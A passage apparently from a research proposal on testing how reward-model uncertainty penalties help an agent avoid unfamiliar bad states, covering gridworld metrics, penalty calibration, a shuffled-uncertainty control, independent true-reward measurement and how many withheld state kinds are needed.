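- **Harm done.** If dirt is worth +0.1 and lava −1, a robot that crosses lava instead of dirt does 1.1 of harm.
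- **Opportunities lost.** If gold is worth +1, a robot that takes the dirt route instead loses 0.9.
- **Questions asked.** A robot that always asks could avoid both kinds of loss, but only by taking up a lot of people's time.

Researchers should set the size of each penalty before they test any withheld kind. For example, they could give every method the penalty that reduces its reward in familiar states by 2%. They should also include a control that shuffles the uncertainty estimates among the responses. If the shuffled penalty worked as well as the real one, the benefit would come from weaker optimization and not from knowing which rewards are unreliable.

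Researchers need to measure the true reward independently of the reward models, because comparing the models' scores can't reveal an error they all share. In a gridworld, researchers can define the true reward themselves. With language models, they could use problems with checkable answers and have people label extra outputs of the kind that training might favor, as Dandapanthula and colleagues recommend. Withholding a kind of state is also harder with a language model, which may have been trained on text about lava even if the human comparisons never mention it. Researchers could compare reward models with and without relevant pretraining to see how much that text helps.

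The experiment would need to withhold many kinds of bad state, since repeated runs with lava show only how a method handles lava. Even if a method avoided all of 20 randomly chosen kinds, its failure rate on other kinds could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.
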